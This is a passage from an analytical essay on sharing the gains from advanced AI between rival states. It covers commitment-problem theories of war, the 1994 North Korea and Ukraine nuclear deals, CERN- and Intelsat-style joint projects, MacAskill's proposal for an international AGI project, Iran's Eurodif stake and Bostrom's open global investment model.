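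A deal that leaves the two sides equal can also become too expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was still well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought America could deter a Soviet attack but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An AI agreement that required each side to spend heavily on watching and matching the other for decades would create a similar temptation to go to war.

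### When the concession itself shifts power

In the cases so far, power has shifted for reasons outside the deal. But what one side gives up is often itself a source of power, so a concession today makes it harder to refuse another tomorrow. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies this with two states that bargain over territory. In each period, one state demands a share and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next period.

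Fearon finds that a state under pressure to give up territory won't fight at once to avoid an endless series of demands, as long as small amounts of territory make only small differences to military strength. The other state can always find a demand small enough to be worth accepting. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", because the state under pressure gives up its territory slice by slice.

How far the concessions go depends on how much strength each additional piece of territory adds. If each piece adds less than the one before, concessions lead towards a stable and roughly equal division. If each adds more, a state that starts out clearly weaker loses everything or nearly everything. These patterns hold for many different bargaining procedures, so better negotiating rules alone would not save the weaker state.

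Computing capacity could work like territory. A country that gets more chips can use them to build better AI, which may help it get or design still more chips. If returns diminish, as some critics of the case for racing expect, a rough balance could last. But if each advance in AI research speeds up the next, a country could lose its whole share of the gains without a war, through concessions that each made sense at the time.

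War becomes possible again in Fearon's model when a small concession causes a sudden jump in strength. His example is the Golan Heights, whose loss would reduce a state's bargaining power much more than their area suggests. The weaker state may then prefer to fight before it gives anything up. Powell finds that small jumps matter less if war always destroys a fixed part of the prize. In one version of the model, with 20% destroyed, the jump has to raise a state's chance of winning by at least 0.25 for war to become possible. Copying the weights of a frontier model might cause a jump that large, if the model were good enough and the recipient had the computers to run it.

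### How well the theory fits actual wars

A war caused by a commitment problem should end by solving it. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem unless one side is destroyed. Of the 104 wars between states that they count from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory. If the two sides could make peace without solving the problem, it is hard to see why it made them fight.

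They conclude that a large, rapid shift is necessary for this type of war but not sufficient. In their model, a war consists of many battles, and a side that attacks by surprise has an advantage in the next one. Peace lasts only if each side can credibly threaten a long and costly war in return. That is difficult because both know they would want to settle soon after the fighting began. Each battle destroys some of what a surprise attack could win, until the temptation to attack is small enough for peace to hold.

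The objection affects the 4.0 in the worked example, which is based on the assumption that one conflict settles everything for good. An attack on a rival's data centres might set it back by only two years, and the attacker would then face the same choice again with an angrier opponent. Preventive attacks on AI projects should therefore be less attractive than the simple model implies. But this doesn't protect the weaker side of a deal, because its rival can still stop paying later if it chooses not to fight.

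Historians and political scientists also disagree about how often shifts in power have caused wars. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare" and cites an older finding that weaker states, not dominant ones, started most of the major wars of the twentieth century. Powell himself suspects that few real shifts exceed the bargaining surplus, since a country falling behind can usually spend more on its army.

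Chadefaux suggests that dangerous shifts in power may be rare because states avoid them, by arming less than they could or by leaving a neighbour alone. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) supports the basic mechanism with a laboratory experiment. In a two-stage bargaining game, people chose to fight less often when the shift in power between the stages was smaller. The players had far less at stake than governments do, but unlike historians, the experimenters could vary the size of the shift.

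### North Korea in 1994: paying for a freeze

In 1994, the United States took part in two bargains over nuclear weapons that depended on promises about a future in which one side would be stronger. In the first, North Korea was the rising side. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction and a plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. The larger reactors might eventually have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States was far stronger but stood to lose much of its freedom to act once North Korea had an arsenal, and that June the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon.

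The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze these facilities under international inspection and later to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. The United States also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards normal relations.

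North Korea stopped its plutonium programme almost at once. The oil came every year, though often late. The United States did not lift most of its trade restrictions until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea never received either of the new reactors. It expelled the inspectors, restarted its existing reactor, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

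Critics of the agreement say North Korea cheated by taking the oil while looking for another way to build the bomb. The agreement's defenders reply that Washington was slow to deliver what it had promised, and that a hostile Congress made the promises less believable from the start. They also argue that the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium over an enrichment programme that was still years from producing a weapon. There is good evidence for both the cheating and the delays. North Korea showed American visitors a modern enrichment plant in 2010, which makes it hard to argue that the suspicions about enrichment were baseless.

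The freeze did shrink the shift in power for eight years. But North Korea kept the reactor, the plutonium plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, so it could resume its program within months. The United States would not deliver the key reactor components until inspectors had established how much plutonium North Korea had already made. Both sides had left their largest concessions until last, which protected each of them against being cheated but also gave neither much to lose by walking away.

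### Ukraine in 1994: compensation and assurances

Ukraine gave up the source of power itself, the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow had the launch codes, but Ukraine had physical custody and might in time have gained full control.

The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on compensation in Moscow on 14 January 1994. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and offered Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle its missiles. Russia also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's debt for oil and gas.

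On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. All four signatories agreed to consult if a dispute arose. The three powers also promised to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

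The exchange of warheads for fuel worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. The assurances lasted until 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. In 2022, it invaded the rest of the country. Russia's leaders have claimed that the change of government in Kyiv in 2014 released them from the memorandum. They have also claimed that its only real obligation was not to use nuclear weapons, though the text plainly contains others.

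The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional weapons and nobody else would reliably defend it. His prediction looks very good today. Steven Miller argued in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that a nuclear Ukraine would make conflict with Russia more dangerous. Others add that Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to build a usable arsenal, while its economy was collapsing and Western governments opposed the effort. Russia might have attacked before the work was finished. On this view, Ukraine gave up weapons it could not have kept for long, and got reasonable terms in return.

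Both views may be right about different parts of the bargain. Ukraine did well out of trading warheads for fuel, which arrived within months. The promise about its borders had to hold for decades, and by the time Russia broke it, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. The United States and Britain later sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but the memorandum did not require either.

### What is different about AI

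Warships take years to build and nuclear reactors are hard to hide, but if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, power might shift between one committee meeting and the next. In the model, spreading the shift over three periods instead of one made a deal possible. A fast transition makes a deal harder because rivals have too little time to pay much, notice a problem or agree on a response.

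Secrecy makes this worse. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the people inside have found a much better way to train a model. Inspectors in North Korea faced a similar problem, because they could confirm that the reactor was off while enrichment continued elsewhere. A country that opened its laboratories to prove that it was complying might also reveal the methods its rival needs to catch up, which is much more than a warhead count gives away.

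Fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to restrain the rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to AGI in which the winner takes almost everything and a failure ruins both sides. Tan assumes that if one side holds back, its rival will go ahead anyway and expose both to the same danger. Under that assumption, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting, so both rush. Tan contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that restraint can be stable before a race has begun if the expected harm is larger than the advantage of being first.

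Tan proposes, among other remedies, giving the runner-up a share of the prize. This helps only if the runner-up expects the winner to hand it over. According to Tan, inspections slow the race while the systems are still in development but become destabilizing at the "breakout" stage, when one side is close to finishing. The declining side also has the most reason to act at this stage.

The two nuclear bargains concerned a technology that everyone knew would work. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a large shift in power, and this makes it easier to wait. In the worked example, the declining side could get up to 6.4 by waiting if there were no shift, but only 1.45 if the worst shift in the table happened. Even in the best case, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of that shift is below about 48%. A government that puts the chance at 10% can wait, while one that puts it at 80% may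 feel it has to act, even if both have the same intelligence reports.

It is also unclear who would benefit, so for now both the United States and China have some reason to want insurance. Any arrangement therefore has to be in place before the uncertainty ends and still work afterwards.

### Four questions for any arrangement

The worked example and the two bargains of 1994 suggest four questions to ask of any plan for dividing the gains from AI.

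1. What does the weaker side still hold after the shift? This includes money it has already received, equipment under its own control and anything the stronger side still needs from it. It doesn't include promises.
2. What does the stronger side lose by breaking the deal? Only losses that would still matter to it after it had become much stronger count. If it could replace within a month whatever the weaker side withheld, the loss is small.
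3. Would the weaker side see a breach in time? It has to find out while it can still do something about it, so a reliable report that arrives after the shift is too late.
4. Does the arrangement change the size of the shift? It may make the shift smaller or slower, leave it as it was, or make it larger by giving the rising side more of what it needs to pull ahead.

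## Multinational projects on the model of CERN and Intelsat

Rival states could also build advanced AI together. Each would then have its own staff inside the project and perhaps some of the equipment on its own territory, so it would not have to rely only on a promise that the others will share the gains. A joint project could be a shared laboratory, a shared company or a worldwide monopoly, and these differ in who owns the result and who can use it.

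### A laboratory, a company and a monopoly

The usual model for a shared research facility is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none of them alone could match the United States or the Soviet Union. A treaty commits members to fund it roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit its success partly to every member sending both a scientist and a political representative.

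CERN shares costs and knowledge but doesn't divide any profits. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, so outsiders can use them as freely as members can. The World Wide Web began at CERN, which put the software in the public domain in 1993, and American companies later made much of the money from it. A frontier AI laboratory that published everything would make its models available to every government and every criminal, but secrecy would remove the open publication that made CERN easy to agree on.

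A shared commercial operator sells a service and is owned by its members. The main example is Intelsat, which several Western governments set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Members bought shares, paid for the service and earned a return on their investment.

Under an international monopoly, states close their own programmes and one body does the work for all of them. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in June 1946, in a plan named after its negotiator, Bernard Baruch. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect less dangerous ones. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

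The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. Under the American timetable, it would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had the only nuclear weapons. Even after the last bomb was destroyed, American scientists would have known how to build another. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which takes the plan as its main inspiration, is generous in describing it as a near success.

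| | What members put in | What they own | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Public money under a treaty, and scientists | A joint laboratory, whose results are public | One vote per country |
| Intelsat | Capital, and fees for use | Shares in the satellites | Votes weighted by use, with larger majorities for major decisions |
| Baruch Plan | Their dangerous nuclear facilities, and the right to run their own | No separate share, because the authority owns or manages everything dangerous | Through the authority, with no veto over punishment |

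Voting rules matter far more in a multinational project with a monopoly on advanced AI than in CERN or Intelsat, because a country that leaves the monopoly may have no alternative. A country that leaves CERN still has its universities, and one that left Intelsat could still lay cables.

### How Intelsat shared control

The United States could build satellites without partners. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, which raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed up. But the United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory. President Kennedy's government also wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in poorer countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries.

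Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history and recommends its early form as a model. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed Intelsat's interim agreements. Members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies also received contracts in proportion to each country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

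Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and limits on the votes of new members kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Europe could thus delay a launch contract, but it couldn't stop one that the United States and the other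 three members wanted. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The first satellite went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year the members began negotiating permanent agreements, as they had promised to do in 1964. The agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management of the system. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies with weighted voting.

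The 40% cap does not prove that a dominant partner will keep a promise to share control, because everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. The Europeans were in a stronger bargaining position in 1971 than in 1964, so the United States was making a concession to partners who were catching up. With AI, the leader may pull further ahead before it has to keep its promise. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow.

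Intelsat also lasted only as long as its strongest members wanted it. From the 1970s it faced competition from domestic satellites, then from regional systems and fibre-optic cables. It had to charge everyone the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones benefited too. Rich members, whose support kept the organisation going, lost interest in paying for uniform prices that benefited poor countries most. The Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

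### Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill draws on this history to propose a detailed design. He admits that many of the details are probably wrong, but he gives specific numbers, which makes the design much easier to test than most such proposals.

There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share secret intelligence with one another, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. The equity, which determines both profits and votes, would go to four groups:

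- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each.
- Countries "in good standing" would share 10%, half of it divided equally among them and half by population.
- Other members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares too, but only countries could vote.

The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would also have to stop training models outside the project that use more than $10^{27}$ calculations, a limit set in the draft treaty that the project could change later. MacAskill's design has the shares and weighted votes of Intelsat, but it is meant to create a monopoly, as the Baruch Plan was.

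Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the choice of company, the principles the AI follows, and when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four of the smaller ones could block a major decision.

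The second condition, the rule about founders, is the main check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% that is for sale and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Only the rule about founders would then stop it, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that rule out, probably by oversight.

The draft has a similar gap on control over income. Its list of major decisions doesn't include when to pay out profits, so it seems the United States could vote to reinvest everything for ten years, leaving its partners with shares in a very valuable project that paid them nothing in that time. This problem is familiar to minority shareholders in ordinary companies, but they can at least go to court.

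### What the design offers China

China could apply to join as an ordinary member. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make this easier, and he leaves China off because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. If China stayed outside but stopped training frontier models and didn't attack members, it would count as a country in good standing. It could then buy limited access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

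China has about 17% of the world's population, so its free share of the equity would be a little under 1%. In the earlier example of a side payment, the weaker side held out for 24% of the prize, or 7.2% with diminishing returns. China would be satisfied with 1% only if it thought it had almost no chance of winning or valued access and trade very highly. It could apply to buy more shares, but the members could vote to keep it out.

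The order of events is also bad for China. It would have to stop its most advanced work at the start, but the promise about its sovereignty would matter most after the project succeeded. Ukraine made a similar trade in 1994, but it at least received the reactor fuel within months.

Even the founders would face a version of this problem. Like the Intelsat agreements of 1964, the draft treaty is interim, and members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Delay helped the weaker members in the 1960s, but if AGI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the other founders would renegotiate their shares when they had the least bargaining power. They would be safer fixing the permanent terms beforehand and requiring their consent to any change.

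### "CERN for AI" in 2025 and 2026

The projects that governments have started are far smaller, and none includes both the United States and China. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of investment in AI to supplement €150 billion of private pledges. The Commission presented this as its promised "CERN for AI", according to Science|Business (2025). In April, the EU said in an action plan that CERN's ambition had inspired its "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as AIwire (2025) reported.

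The European plans only slightly resemble CERN. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic and didn't imply a role for Switzerland, which hosts CERN. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories, object that the plans have no treaty and no single site where researchers would gather before returning home. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of what such a body would be for.

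In February 2026, the European Commission opened a competition to train one European frontier model. The winner was to receive a year's use of up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs them. The Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which plans an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.

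The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. The seven states are preparing a public consortium, open to others, that will own a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The founders have not said how they will license the results, so it is not yet clear what members would get that non-members wouldn't. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

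The states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. In October 2025, American computing clusters had the equivalent of 1.08 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to figures in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. If the chips are of similar quality, the new laboratory would have about 1% of the computing power the United States had more than a year earlier.

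Abecassis and colleagues propose a much bigger project, in which "AI bridge powers" would build frontier models together without the United States or China. These are countries with talent and computing capacity, but not enough of either to compete alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers and in return get licences to use the models, either on equal terms or in proportion to their contributions. The aim is to avoid having to choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind without them.

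Estimates of the cost vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates $500 billion over four years for a similar coalition. Most of the difference arises because Leicht prices a whole programme, including up to $300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion in subsidies and compensation to keep voters' support. He describes his numbers as guesses and doesn't expect governments to undertake the programme, but a coalition would have to buy most of these things to stay at the frontier.

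### What Iran got from Eurodif

Iran's stake in Eurodif, a European company that enriched uranium in southern France, shows what can happen to a minority owner after the partners fall out. In 1974, the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build Eurodif's plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. It also owned 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through a 40% stake in Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

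The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had no interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the purchases, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. France replied that Iran owed it money for the cancelled orders. Under a partial settlement, France repaid $330 million and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987).

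By 1991, Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. Its foreign minister went to Paris to settle the debt, but his last-minute request for enriched uranium stopped the signing, according to French newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France said the fuel contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any uranium. The final settlement gave Iran a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so in real terms Iran got back considerably less than it had lent.

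Iran remained a shareholder, but the 1991 accords gave it no access to the technology and no right to the uranium. According to the annual report of Areva, the French state-controlled company that ran the plant, Sofidif only took part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board and received dividends. Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) reported that an Areva spokeswoman called Iran a "sleeping partner" that had never received a gram of enriched uranium. The plant closed in 2012, after supplying nearly 100 reactors around the world over 33 years.

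France was only partly to blame, because Iran cancelled first, and by 1991 Western governments had imposed sanctions and had reasons not to send Iran uranium. But AI projects may also have to last through revolutions and sanctions. Iran recovered most of its money and kept its shares, but it lost the use of the plant because the plant was in France, under French law, and France controlled the technology. If AI follows this pattern, a junior partner can expect its claim to income to last longer than its claim to use the systems.

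The refusal also hurt France and its allies. Iran has cited Eurodif ever since as proof that it can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. A breach can therefore spread the technology that the joint project was meant to keep in one place.

### Objections to joint ownership

Intelsat brought allies together, while the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Americans avoided negotiating through the UN partly because they feared the Soviets would stall. Forethought argues that a small group can agree quickly and admit others later. Intelsat was open to nearly every state, but the Soviet Union could ignore it because most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic. China can't do the same with an AI project that might make its army obsolete.

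Current politics makes late entry harder. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates AI supply chains, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has joined both, but the US State Department says that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they substantively engage in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. An AGI project that grew out of either group would probably begin as an alliance against the other.

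A project of allies could still be worth having because it might prevent one president or company from controlling the most powerful systems, which is largely why MacAskill favours it. He thinks partners would demand checks and balances because each would fear domination by the others. Those checks would protect Germany and Japan from the United States but do much less for China.

The majority owner might also seize the project. The American government could nationalise the data centres on its territory as soon as AGI worked, whatever the treaty said. It might do so without considering its partners. Leicht describes how the United States used export controls in 2026 to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, over domestic worries about cybersecurity. Allied countries lost access as a side effect.

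MacAskill proposes several safeguards so that the United States couldn't simply carry on alone. Half the computing capacity would be in other founding countries, the model weights would be divided, and there would be kill switches. The partners could also stop supplying the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips and that nobody can currently replace. This threat is strong while the United States still needs more chips, but Forethought notes that the dependence could end once it had enough chips to develop AGI. If AGI could then design and build what ASML makes, the threat would have very little force.

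Leicht worries that the United States could lure members out of a coalition that excludes it, for example by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. He suggests that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start and forfeit their equity if they leave early. This arrangement works best before the project succeeds, when no single member can leave with the result.

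Sharing can also spread dangerous knowledge. Europe's two joint uranium enrichment companies treated secrets differently. Only France had access to Eurodif's technology, while Britain, Germany and the Netherlands shared Urenco's under a treaty, so all three could judge how the company should invest. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, and Pakistan used them in its bomb programme. Eurodif's secrecy was better for non-proliferation, but it left Iran with nothing it could use once France stopped cooperating.

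For AI, the obvious compromise is to give a few founders full technical access and let everyone else use the models as a service. That limits theft, but it leaves the other partners more exposed if the agreement were breached. A founder whose engineers had worked on the models could rebuild some of what it lost, while a partner that had only used them over the internet would be in Iran's position. Rivals will find this especially hard, because the technical knowledge that would reassure China is what the United States least wants it to have.

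Finally, committees are slow. Abecassis and colleagues warn that seeking consensus has delayed earlier multinational projects, and they want appointed managers to run the project they propose, with only general oversight from governments. Intelsat shows that multinational projects can move quickly. Its members signed two years after Congress passed the founding law, and the first satellite flew eight months later, though the permanent agreements took four years. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a frontier AI initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. The seven-country laboratory that seems to have grown out of this plan should open about a year after that date.

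If several governments had to agree before anyone deployed a dangerous model, they would have more time to test it. MacAskill wants a monopoly partly to allow such pauses, but a project with competitors could lose the race by waiting. He proposes funding training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the members would be far enough ahead to be cautious. Runs of that size would also bring AGI closer and give outsiders more reason to be afraid.

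### The four questions

1. **What does the weaker side still hold after the shift?** In a CERN-style laboratory, it has its own researchers and what they have learned, though that may soon be out of date. In Intelsat for AGI, a founder also has data centres on its territory and any dividends already paid. Its remaining shares are worth something only while the United States respects them. Under a full monopoly it may hold less than before it joined, because it has closed its own programme.

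2. **What does the stronger side lose by breaking the deal?** The United States would lose foreign staff, chipmaking equipment and up to half the project's computing capacity. That would be a severe loss while the systems were still in development. Once they could replace the staff and design the equipment, the loss might be no more than a temporary shortage of computing power.

3. **Would the weaker side see a breach in time?** Joint projects do well here. Foreign engineers who work in a data centre every day could notice a diverted batch of chips or a locked door long before a satellite showed anything. They would be much less likely to notice a second, secret laboratory. The warning also has to reach a government that can still act on it.

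4. **Does the arrangement change the size of the shift?** It makes the shift smaller among members with real technical access, because they advance together. It makes the shift larger between members and outsiders, since the members combine their money, chips and talent. A project led by the United States without China would therefore increase the danger between the two main rivals. Including China would reduce the danger only if it had the technical access to follow the work and enough votes to block the decisions it feared most.

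## Foreign shareholding in AI companies

A state that can't join a multinational project on acceptable terms could instead buy shares in companies already building advanced AI, which would require money and a willing seller but no treaty.

A share is property its owner holds now. It gives a proportional claim on whatever the company pays out, with or without voting rights, and the owner of a listed share can usually sell it within a day. A seat in a joint project like Intelsat depends on a treaty, and a state may have to close its own laboratories to get one. Someone with only a promise of future profits owns nothing until the company earns them and pays.

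The right to sell shares helps with the timing problem of side payments. In the earlier example, A couldn't raise 24 in advance, but it could give shares worth 24 to B, who could sell them before power shifted. The buyer would bear the risk that A never pays, so B would get a good price only while investors still trusted A to pay.

A state that buys shares in a foreign AI company gets insurance, since the shares should rise if the company wins the race. It doesn't get any of the expected gains for free, because the market price already includes them. Two rivals could also insure each other without cash by swapping shares. If Chinese funds held 20% of the American companies and American funds held 20% of the Chinese ones, each country would get a fifth of the profits even if the other country's companies won everything.

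### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while investors from all over the world own them. He calls this "basically the status quo", with some improvements. In his fullest example, a single American company leads:

1. The company sells shares on a stock exchange to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere. Charities that aim to benefit all of humanity ideally own a significant part.
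2. It issues several classes of shares, all with a claim on profits but with different voting rights. In his illustration, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone can buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy the others.
3. Foreign governments and their citizens can buy shares even if their country is a rival, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
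4. The US government keeps its power to regulate the company and stop dangerous work. But it pledges not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties.
5. The company puts a significant part of its data centres in other countries, as far as security allows. A government that seized the company would then miss some of its assets, and the host countries could seize those themselves.

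The share classes allow the United States to share income without sharing much power. Suppose the company has 99 Class A shares with one vote each and one Class C share with 1,000 votes. If China owns 20 of the Class A shares, it gets 20% of the profits but only 1.8% of the votes. The holder of the Class C share gets 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes.

China would also receive less than 20% of the income, because the United States taxes the company first. The federal corporate tax takes 21 dollars of every 100 dollars of profit at the standard rate. A 20% shareholder then has a claim on 15.8 dollars, so the US government would receive more than China even if it owned no shares. Bostrom would allow higher taxes on extreme gains and rules out only rates that come close to confiscation. But if the rate rose to 60%, China's claim would fall to 8 dollars, and it might be hard to say whether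 the United States had broken its pledge.

### Is worldwide ownership more equal?

Bostrom argues that his model would spread the gains more equally than an AGI project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything.

He assumes that all Americans would have equal stakes in a nationalised project and that nobody else would have any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. The Gini coefficient is $G = 1 - 2B$, where $B$ is the area under the curve showing the share owned by the poorest $x$% of people. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1, so $B$ is the area of a triangle, 0.5 × 0.042 = 0.021, and $G$ is about 0.96.

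Nobody has precisely measured the Gini coefficient for worldwide stock ownership. Bostrom starts from 0.889, an estimate for all wealth, and suggests 0.90 to 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of total wealth. He expects taxes and competition to spread the gains in his model more widely.

The comparison leaves out the owners' nationality, which matters most for preventing conflict. The Gini coefficient can be the same whether rich Americans own almost everything or rich Americans and rich Chinese own equal amounts. Foreigners own only about a fifth of American shares. If hardly any of those foreigners are Chinese, the Chinese government has little reason to care whether the coefficient is 0.96 or 0.91. The poorer half of humanity owns almost no shares and would get close to nothing in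 either case.

The estimate is also for shares in general, and leading AI companies may have fewer owners. Votes can be even more concentrated than ownership. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, control 50.1% of its votes through a joint company, and a trust generally elects most of the board, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The founders own only about 9% of the shares, judging by the stakes and fortunes listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet own roughly 11% and 10%, but their shares carry no votes.

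### Who owns the leading companies in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) priced its first public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so the public could buy only about 5% of it. OpenAI has put off its own offering until at least 2027. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June.

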